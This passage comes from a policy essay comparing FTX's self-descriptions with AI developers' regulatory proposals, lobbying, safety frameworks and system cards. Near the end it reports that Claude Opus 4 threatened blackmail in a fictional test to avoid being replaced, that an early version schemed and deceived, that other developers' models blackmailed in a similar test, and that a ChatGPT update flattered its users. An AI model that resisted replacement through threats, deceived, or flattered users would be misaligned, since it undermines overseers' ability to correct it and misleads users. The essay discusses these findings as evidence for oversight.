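- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gave more detail on the last two. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Authorities could also stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

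| Proposal | Who would examine | Who could block a model | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A federal agency or private testers it licenses | The government | Developers, for security and compliance; no stated rule on testers' fees |
| Hassabis | A standards body under federal oversight | The same body, if its reviews become mandatory | AI companies, which would fund it |
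| Altman | A US-led international forum | The forum, by withholding models and markets | Countries and companies that fail to win certification |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI | Unclear | Presumably taxpayers, since CAISI is a government office |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Developers, which could pay the evaluators directly |
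| Amodei, November | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government, through a defined administrative process | Developers, which would also have to wait before using new models in research |

The names of familiar regulators can make these plans sound stronger than they are. The atomic energy agency cannot shut down a reactor, so Altman's version would depend on what the forum's members were willing to withhold. Under Hassabis's plan, review would at first be voluntary for developers.

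### What the companies did about actual bills

California's SB 1047, from 2024, was the strongest American AI bill of recent years. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act against a developer before any harm occurred. After legislators softened the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The governor vetoed it.

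The laws that did pass are milder. California's SB 53, of September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. New York's RAISE Act followed in December with similar duties. In his June essay, Amodei credited Anthropic with helping to pass both laws, as well as SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. But in June 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was still complaining that the New York bill was too broad. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version, which the governor had brought closer to California's law.

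OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied aggressively against state safety rules across the country, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. OpenAI says only the federal government should regulate AI. This is coherent, since a company that sells one model everywhere has good reasons to want one set of rules. But Congress has passed no such rules, so for now OpenAI's position amounts to opposing most of the binding rules on offer.

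In 2022, while EU officials were deciding which systems the AI Act should treat as high-risk, OpenAI told them that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. The Act became law in 2024, and a year later the EU published a voluntary code to help developers comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

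### What they spent on the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traced $25 million of Leading the Future's money to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, and $100 million to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Public First wanted stricter rules and had ties to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that the networks were independent of them, although OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

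Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a New York Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, based on federal records. Many OpenAI employees were angry about the Bores race, and Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

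He and his wife still gave $50 million over the whole campaign, mostly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Meta put $65 million into the midterms and then got $25 million back (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). Musk spent more than $445 million, several times as much as the two AI networks together, but he has many political causes besides AI, so the figure is poor evidence of what xAI wants from a regulator. These reports do not name Google as a donor.

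Anthropic gave $40 million, in two equal gifts, to Public First Action, the advocacy group behind the Public First network. Anthropic (2026) stated in July that the group could not use either gift to influence an election. It had not said so when it made the first gift in February, and several news outlets reported that the money would support candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in April, and argued that the confusion had helped Public First by making it look like a match for its rival. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, Anthropic's people did give to the campaigns themselves, with Amodei contributing $1 million and other employees $2.15 million in a single quarter.

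### What a request is evidence of

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer might learn something from a job applicant's degree even if the applicant had studied nothing useful. If able people find a degree easier to earn than less able people do, they are more likely to get one. Similarly, observers can learn something about a company from a costly signal, an act that would be more expensive for a company with something to hide than for an honest one. Bankman-Fried gave $40 million to politicians and their committees in 2022, but a donation of that size costs an honest company and a dishonest one the same amount, so the expense alone is not evidence of honesty.

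Bayes' rule shows how much an act should change an overseer's mind. Write *H* for "the company hides a serious problem" and *A* for the act she has observed. Then

P(*H* | *A*) = P(*A* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*A* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*A* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

The left side is the probability that the company is hiding something, given that it did *A*. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 developers hide serious problems, so the overseer starts with a 10 percent probability that any one of them is hiding something. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented to illustrate the method.

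Suppose first that 70 percent of the 900 honest companies and 70 percent of the 100 dishonest ones ask for regulation. That makes 630 honest companies and 70 dishonest ones. Of these 700, 10 percent are dishonest, the same share as among all 1,000 companies, so in this case a company's request is no evidence of whether it is honest.

Now suppose that dishonest companies are twice as likely to ask for regulation, because they benefit more from having friends in government. If 80 percent of them ask and only 40 percent of the honest ones do, she hears from 80 dishonest companies and 360 honest ones. The probability that a company that asks is dishonest rises to 80 out of 440, or about 18 percent. She should look harder at such a company, though it is still probably honest.

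She can learn much more from a costly act. If half of the honest companies and only 10 percent of the dishonest ones perform it, she sees 450 honest companies and 10 dishonest ones do so, and the probability that one of them is dishonest falls to about 2 percent. Among the companies that decline, 90 out of 540 are dishonest, or about 17 percent, which is a little higher than before.

FTX proves that a dishonest company can ask for regulation, but one example can't show how often honest companies ask, so an overseer can't use it to tell which of these cases she is in. She can learn more by asking what the proposed regulator could inspect. The agency that Bankman-Fried wanted had no right to see the accounts where the money was missing, so his request carried little risk of exposure. He would have risked far more by asking for an examiner to compare FTX's bank balances with its customers' balances,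 because that comparison would have revealed the missing money.

A signal can also become less informative once officials start to reward it, because dishonest companies then have more reason to accept its disadvantages. If 40 percent of them copied the act in the example, the probability that a company doing it is dishonest would be about 8 percent instead of 2. An overseer should also treat several acts that came from one decision as one piece of evidence, as when a company publishes an essay, gives interviews about it and sends it to Congress.

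In September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord includes no government oversight, as the Los Angeles Times column pointed out. Because all six companies signed, an official cannot use the signatures to tell them apart.

### Stigler's argument

An honest company may also want regulation for selfish reasons. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. The state can give companies benefits they cannot provide for themselves, including subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. Each of these may be worth a lot to a few firms while costing every consumer a few dollars, so the firms organise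 but consumers don't. The industry can also supply the votes and money that politicians need.

One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had allowed no new major airlines since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when the railways wanted to hold back their new competitors. States with many farm lorries tended to allow heavier loads. So did states where rail journeys were long, since lorries were less of a threat to railways there.

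For AI, the obvious worry is that safety rules will keep out new competitors. The leading developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, as Axios noted, while start-ups and developers of open models would find it much harder. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework weaken this objection but do not remove it. A small start-up would fall below them, but the rules would still apply to a challenger just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders. A company that had already paid for testing and security would also find the rules less of a burden than a rival that had not.

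Amodei's example, the FAA, regulates safety and still exists. The board that Stigler criticised controlled which airlines could fly where and what they could charge, and Congress later abolished it. An AI regulator could resemble either. Its founding law would have to limit it to safety, and officials would have to notice if it began to protect existing developers.

Stigler's theory would lead an overseer to check a company's proposed rule for advantages to that company, and she should do this even if she trusts the company completely. The theory does not imply that a company asking for regulation has anything to hide.

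### The "SBF strategy" and other objections

Some critics accuse AI companies of an "SBF strategy", after Bankman-Fried's initials. They say the companies call loudly for regulation to look responsible, then steer oversight to a body too weak to constrain them. The Los Angeles Times column likens OpenAI's choice of CAISI and the White House accord to Bankman-Fried's preference for the CFTC over the SEC. It also quotes Altman calling for a "lighter touch regulatory stance".

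The comparison with FTX is fair on the choice of regulator. Officials should be suspicious when a company recommends the weakest candidate. But Bankman-Fried also had a theft to hide, whereas an AI company may prefer a lenient regulator simply because complying with a strict one is expensive.

David Sacks complained that one company wanted too much regulation, whereas the column accuses the industry of wanting too little. In October 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Both complaints could be right if a rule were strict for newcomers and lenient for the firms that proposed it. The laws Anthropic had backed do not fit that description well. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in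 annual revenue, as Anthropic said in reply. Sacks was also not neutral, since the administration he served was trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, argues that executives talk as if AI companies operated in a legal vacuum, when product liability, tort law and other long-standing rules already apply to them. She wrote that policymakers should look to those laws and not to "online manifestoes and blog posts" by chief executives. If a company can persuade officials that nothing can happen until Congress acts, it gains years in which nobody enforces existing laws.

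In his November essay, Amodei gives her part of what she wants. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as writing that new rules should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also argues that liability is not enough, which is hard to dispute if the worst harms are as large as he fears.

### Which acts were costly?

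Anthropic has the most replies to these charges, so it gets most of the scrutiny here. Amodei (2026) mentioned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse the company of regulatory capture when it argues for rules. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it has supported laws that bind it, proposed letting the government block its models, and delayed its own training.

**Support for state laws.** Supporting SB 53 placed only a small burden on Anthropic, because the law mostly requires developers to publish documents of a kind that Anthropic already published. The law also binds companies that opposed it, so Anthropic's support added to its own burden only by making passage more likely. Still, the law somewhat separates honest companies from dishonest ones, because its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a greater burden for a developer with something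 to conceal. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, but this is weak evidence that they had anything to conceal, since both had ordinary commercial reasons to avoid state rules.

The power to block models was a much smaller concession in the October draft than it sounds in an essay, because the draft set a billion-dollar threshold and required a judge's order. It looks smaller still beside existing practice. In June 2026, as The Straits Times recalled, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Officials did not have to convince a court then, but under the draft they would have. A company that had lost three weeks of sales this way might well want such protection for honest reasons, but a bill that makes it harder for the government to halt a company's models is not a sacrifice by the company.

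Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. He was harsher after the November essay. He agreed with much of it but pointed out that Anthropic had used its influence in Washington to support only one federal bill, which did not contain what the essay recommended. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He proposed that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and then ask Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly.

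That would be a good test, but President Trump can veto what Congress passes after Democrats take control in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. A company risks little by supporting a bill that everyone expects to fail. An overseer would learn more from the amendments that Anthropic's lobbyists request if a bill has a real chance of becoming law, as she could have in 2024 from the company's letters about SB 1047.

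**The training delay.** Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour follows its developer's intentions). Mynavi News reported that Anthropic would wait longer if these improvements were not ready in January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Because competing developers release new models every few months, a six-week delay is expensive, and probably the most expensive item on this list.

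It is less clear that the delay would have cost a dishonest company more than an honest one. A developer that had secretly found a serious problem would also want to delay. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, but outsiders have only his word for that and for the original start date. The delay also did not stop Anthropic from selling. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that the company had released two new frontier models and listed its shares on the stock market that same month. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons.

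Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI called even that too fast. A company that follows a weaker version of its own proposal still gives something up, but it also shows how much it will give up when its rivals don't have to do the same.

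Bullock calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company. If that is about right, its $40 million in donations is 0.004 percent of its value. The donations are good evidence that Anthropic wants AI policy to move in a certain direction, but poor evidence about whether it hides anything. The same is true of the tens of millions that Meta and Brockman have given to oppose regulation, which are no more a sign of fraud than Anthropic's donations.

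**Embedded evaluators.** In September Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Of everything on the list, this comes closest to a true costly signal. An honest developer loses some privacy and engineering time, but one that is hiding a failed test or a serious incident also risks discovery. That risk depends on what the evaluators may see and publish, and on whether they are independent of the company. thezvi writes that neither company has yet given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Honest companies have trade secrets too, so the restriction does not prove bad faith, but the commitment is weaker evidence of honesty because a dishonest company runs less risk of being found out.

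Critics to Amodei's left think that even sincere concessions could do harm. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose later, so a regulator that approved models one by one might give dangerous development a "stamp of approval". If they are right, an overseer could correctly conclude that a company is honest and still be wrong to rely on its judgement that a model is safe.

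### FTX's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic also has a direct connection with FTX. In April 2022, when it was about a year old, it announced a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried. His companies put in $500 million of that for roughly 8 percent of Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the entire stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

Amodei has since said that he saw warning signs in Bankman-Fried and therefore sold him shares without voting rights and kept him off the board. He said this after FTX collapsed, when anyone would want to have been suspicious. But even if he noticed nothing, Sequoia and the other professional investors who put money into FTX itself made the same mistake.

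The investment counts against Anthropic, as people sometimes suggest, only if a developer with something to hide was more likely than an honest one to receive it. The same test applies to a request to be regulated. There is no obvious reason to think the investment fails to fit an honest developer. Bankman-Fried was rich, respected and interested in the dangers of AI, and he was looking for investments that would grow, so an honest start-up had good reason to accept $500 million from him in early 2022. His fraud concerned where he got the money, so it is not evidence about how Anthropic tests its models or reports the results.

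The profit on the shares doesn't count in Anthropic's favour either, since it shows only that investors came to value the company more highly. The investment would count against Anthropic if the company had known that the money belonged to FTX's customers, or had given Bankman-Fried a hidden favour in return, but nobody has produced evidence of either.

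## How much can an overseer rely on what a company publishes about itself?

Besides asking for rules, companies describe their own conduct in testimony, on social media and in reports. Two such claims by FTX were wrong. Anyone could have disproved most of the first in an afternoon, but nobody outside the company could have disproved the second.

### Insured deposits and the automatic risk system

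The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, normally up to $250,000 each, when an American bank fails. On 20 July 2022, after several crypto firms had collapsed, Brett Harrison, the president of FTX's American arm, FTX US, tweeted that wages employers paid into FTX US went into "individually FDIC-insured bank accounts in the users' names". He also wrote that customers' stocks were in insured brokerage accounts.

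The FDIC answered on 18 August with a cease-and-desist letter, *Potential Violations of Section 18(a)(4) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2022). FTX US was not an insured bank, and the FDIC does not insure brokerage accounts, stocks or crypto. Its insurance covers only the failure of a bank, so even a customer whose dollars were in an insured bank would have had no claim on the FDIC if FTX had failed or spent them. The FDIC's rules also require any non-bank that advertises insurance to name the bank, and the FDIC objected that Harrison had not done so.

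Harrison deleted the tweet and wrote that FTX had not meant to mislead anyone or to suggest that FTX US itself was insured. Bankman-Fried also apologised, and said that the banks FTX worked with had insurance but FTX did not.

A sceptical customer could have checked the FDIC's public list of insured banks and found that FTX US was not on it. She could also have read on the FDIC's website that stocks are not covered. But she could not have checked whether her wages were in an account in her own name, because only the bank could confirm that and Harrison had not named the bank.

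The tweet was about FTX US, and most of the missing money had belonged to customers of the Bahamas exchange, so correcting it did little to reveal the shortfall. But officials learned from it, three months before the collapse, that a senior executive had misdescribed how safe customers' money was. That gave them good reason to ask for documents supporting the group's other claims.

One of those other claims was about risk. Bankman-Fried told Congress in December 2021 that FTX had a "24/7 risk engine" and that its "risk parameters are transparent" (transcript in House Committee on Financial Services, *Digital Assets and the Future of Finance*, 2022). Two months later, he told a Senate committee that FTX dealt with at-risk accounts "immediately, in real time, 24/7/365" (Bankman-Fried, *Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2022). He meant the software that sold a customer's positions when her collateral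 ran short. FTX's application to clear trades without brokers relied on the same idea.

Alameda was exempt from liquidation. The CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) alleges that FTX's programmers wrote the exemption into the exchange's code and that the software could not liquidate Alameda under any conditions. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) dates the exemption to about May 2020, some 19 months before the House hearing, and alleges that Bankman-Fried told investors Alameda was an ordinary customer with no special privileges. These are only allegations, but Gary Wang's testimony about the code supports them.

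A customer could have tested the risk engine on her own account by borrowing, letting her collateral fall and watching the software sell her positions. She could have repeated the test on a hundred accounts with the same result, because FTX's description was accurate for practically every customer. To discover that Alameda was exempt, she would have needed the code, each account's settings or Alameda's balance, none of which FTX published.

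An official could at least have asked whether the rule applied to every account, including those of firms Bankman-Fried owned, but the answer might have been false. According to the CFTC, Caroline Ellison said in a media appearance in August 2022 that Alameda received no "special treatment" from FTX. The question would have been most useful alongside a request for the list of exempt accounts.

An overseer who reads that an AI developer blocks dangerous requests should likewise ask which users are exempt, because a safeguard can work for nearly all users and still be switched off for some. There can be good reasons for this. Security researchers may need a model that answers questions about hacking, and employees often use a model before its safeguards are finished.

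### Past facts, present safeguards, promises and forecasts

Both of FTX's claims were about facts at the time. AI developers publish such claims too, but they mix them with promises and predictions, often in the same paragraph. An overseer needs different evidence for each kind of statement.

A developer might say that before releasing a model, it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, and that the model scored below some level. To verify this claim about the past, an overseer would look at the dated records and the model's full answers, and have somebody repeat the test on the same version of the model.

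She should also ask for a list of every test the developer ran, because a company can mislead her with results that are all true. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing a certain test by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so a developer that published only its best result would have a 65 percent chance of being able to report a pass. Nobody has to intend this. Engineers who improve a test after a bad result, and stop improving it after a good one, will get a milder version of the same effect.

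Claims about current safeguards go out of date. A developer may say that it filters dangerous requests or that only a few employees can copy a model's weights. Outsiders can test the first claim by attacking the filter themselves, as FTX's customers could have tested its risk engine. To test the second, somebody has to inspect the access records and try to get access to the weights without authorization. Either result holds only for the day of the test and the accounts tested, so the overseer needs to know about later changes.

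When a company publishes a promise, an overseer can check right away whether it has a date and a measure, and who is free to change it, but she can check only later whether the company kept it. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received computing power on that scale. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained as he left that safety had taken a back seat to products, and Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Unlike most such promises, this one included a number, but outsiders could not follow its progress because OpenAI never published accounts of the computing power it used.

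Forecasts are the hardest claims to check. "The risk of catastrophe from this model is very low" is a prediction about everything people will do with the model, though it is worded like a finding. An overseer can examine the reasoning and keep a record of how often the developer's forecasts come true. Such a record works reasonably well for common events, such as how soon a model will pass a certain test, but hardly works for disasters. If one developer puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, a year without one has a probability of 99 percent on the first forecast and 90 percent on the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.1.

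Much of what an overseer most wants to know about a frontier model falls into these last two groups. FTX's claims were easier to judge than an AI developer's because the right records would have shown whether they were true.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect the weights and report publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gives a company a point for each question where its publications up to the end of 2024 contain enough evidence. Two members of the research team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76 percent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

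The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed a year after the first group.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent (22.9 percent in a later passage of the paper). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect employees who might steal or leak the weights.

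These zeros may partly have innocent explanations. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models, and any company has reason not to reveal its security measures to potential thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence of each measure, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

The larger limit is that the study scored only public evidence, although just one of the eight commitments required publishing anything. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, as the researchers acknowledge. The opposite error is just as possible, because a company can get a point for a document without doing what the document describes. FTX's Bahamas company had a policy, dated August 2021, on keeping customers' assets separate. In the policy, which the CFTC quotes, the company promised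 protection against its "using customer monies to finance its own operations". If FTX had published that policy, a researcher using this method could have given it full marks for protecting deposits.

Some high scores also mean little. The companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, but companies also publish that information to advertise their models.

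Two other projects publish scores regularly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by researchers at Stanford, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Companies can submit information and contest their scores, and the team collects public evidence on those that do not take part. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from new questions and new companies. Some of the team also worked on the White House study, so the two are not fully independent.

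The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much tighter limits on advanced AI. Its staff collect public documents and send companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. No company got higher than a C+ overall, or higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Experts can judge quality, which yes-or-no questions don't measure, but their grades depend more on their opinions.

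| Company | White House study (evidence to end of 2024) | Transparency index (2025) | Safety index (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | D |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | D |

OpenAI came first in the White House study but scored below average in the transparency index, where IBM was far ahead of every other company. The scores are compatible because the transparency index includes many questions about training data and computing power that the White House commitments left out. But an official who saw only one of these columns could trust a very different company from an official who saw only the other. None of the three columns shows how often a model fails. I would use them mainly as lists of questions, and ask a company with a low score for the missing documents.

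### System cards that came late or not at all

A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It is most useful on the day of release, when customers and officials have to decide how far to trust the model. In 2025, three of the leading developers released a model without publishing its card that day.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google had said that the first version was an "experimental" release and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

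OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card. A spokesman said it was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the omission. Before the card appeared, Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

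These answers may all be true. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and a company can test a model properly and be slow to write up the results. But Google and OpenAI each relied on a label they had chosen themselves, and an outsider could not tell a developer that was late with its paperwork from one that had not done the tests.

California's SB 53 has reduced this freedom. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, a category it defines by the computing power used in training. A company can still argue about whether a model is new, but it cannot avoid publishing the report by calling the model experimental.

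### Promises that the company can rewrite

In the original 2023 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors carried on. Anthropic's new policy also added regular reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals.

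Kaplan's argument is strategically reasonable, since the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue. But the competition he described was easy to foresee in 2023, and the pledge was useful to outsiders because it made no exception for competition. Any official, employee or customer who relied on the pledge when judging Anthropic was relying on something the company could withdraw on its own.

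OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025. Its revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce any such change and check that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Under both frameworks, each company's safety measures now depend partly on what its competitors do. This makes its promises harder to rely on, because an overseer would have to predict the competitors' behaviour as well.

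The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of a promise that had not changed. OpenAI released this model for programmers on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises OpenAI, alleged that the company's framework required extra safeguards at that level, in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group said OpenAI had broken the law.

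OpenAI denied this and said it was confident that it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had High cyber capability and could also work by itself for long periods, and that its evidence suggested this model could not work by itself for that long. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

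I do not think outsiders can tell from the framework alone which reading OpenAI intended. OpenAI could have avoided the question by clarifying the text before the release. Instead, it explained its reading in the system card, after deciding to release the model, so it was interpreting its own rule when one answer would have delayed a product. That would be a poor arrangement even if OpenAI's reading was right.

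### Bad news that no law required

The Midas Project built its case by comparing two documents that OpenAI itself published. A company that published nothing would have been much harder to accuse, and this is the main argument for taking voluntary reports seriously despite their gaps.

Developers have also disclosed serious problems with their own models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of trials, even when the replacement shared its values. The card also reported that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. In the same month, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made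 ChatGPT flatter its users. It admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good.

No American law required either company to publish these facts. The facts were embarrassing, which makes them more believable than good news from the same source. FTX published nothing comparable about Alameda.

An overseer should still be careful about how much she infers from such disclosures, because both companies were describing problems they had already acted on. Apollo's warning was about an early version, and OpenAI had withdrawn the update. It is much easier to be candid about a problem after fixing it. She also cannot tell from a frank report what the company left out, and a long, unflattering system card may persuade readers that it is complete when it is not.

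Comparing companies by the problems they disclose would also be a mistake. A month after the Opus 4 card, Anthropic published a similar blackmail test of models from several developers. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of trials, and xAI's Grok 3 Beta and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Anthropic was testing its competitors' products and had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the exact figures matter less than the similarity. GPT-4.1 had no system card, and someone who read only the cards would have thought Claude was unusual.

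If officials and newspapers treat the company that reports a problem as the only one that has it, the others will learn to report less. An overseer can reduce this danger by asking every developer for the same tests.

### Should a developer certify its own models?

Futures exchanges may self-certify new products. Self-certification goes further than publishing a report because the company's own statement satisfies a legal requirement. Goldsmith Romero gave Congress three reasons not to extend it to newly regulated crypto exchanges. She was discussing which tokens an exchange may offer, but most of her reasoning also applies to which AI models a developer may release.

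Her first reason was that the market was new and different. Futures exchanges each listed their own contracts, which traded nowhere else, and many had performed regulatory duties for decades. Crypto exchanges had no such experience, and the tokens they listed were controlled by private issuers and traded in dozens of places. AI developers are as inexperienced as the crypto exchanges were, but they differ in how much control they keep over their models. A model that runs only on its developer's servers resembles a futures contract, since the developer can watch its use and withdraw it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies can run anywhere, so a mistaken certificate is much harder to correct.

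Her second reason was that an exchange might not know enough to certify that nobody could easily manipulate a token's price, especially if the token was thinly traded around the world. If the exchange listed its own token, it might even be the manipulator. I think this is the strongest of her three reasons when applied to AI. Even a developer cannot be sure how its model will behave outside its tests. A developer would also always be certifying a product it had spent heavily to build and was eager to sell, whereas an exchange only occasionally certifies its own token.

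The third reason was regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business to fall under the rules or the regulator that suits it best. An exchange that certified a security as a commodity would in effect have chosen the CFTC over the SEC. Oversight of American AI developers is not split between two agencies in this way, so this reason does not carry over directly. But a developer that decides for itself whether a model is experimental, or whether its capabilities are high enough to trigger extra safeguards, is choosing which rules apply to it. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex were both about such decisions.

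However, developers release models every few months, and a slow or poorly informed official might delay useful products without making them safer. A signed certificate can also make a company more careful if a false one carries penalties.

Goldsmith Romero was open to a compromise in which an exchange would certify some things and not others, as long as the CFTC kept significant oversight. Similarly, an AI developer could certify that it had run specified tests on a specified version of a model and kept all the results. An inspector could later check that statement against the records. The developer would not certify that its safeguards were good enough, or that the model was too weak to need them, because no record can confirm those judgements and the developer has money at stake in them.

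## Who should check an AI developer's claims, and who should pay them?

An inspector can compare a developer's certificate with its records only if she understands the records, can see the ones that matter, and does not depend on the company. Two accounting firms examined FTX, and both approved its accounts for 2020 and 2021, though FTX's code exempted Alameda from liquidation for most of that time.

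### How FTX passed its audits

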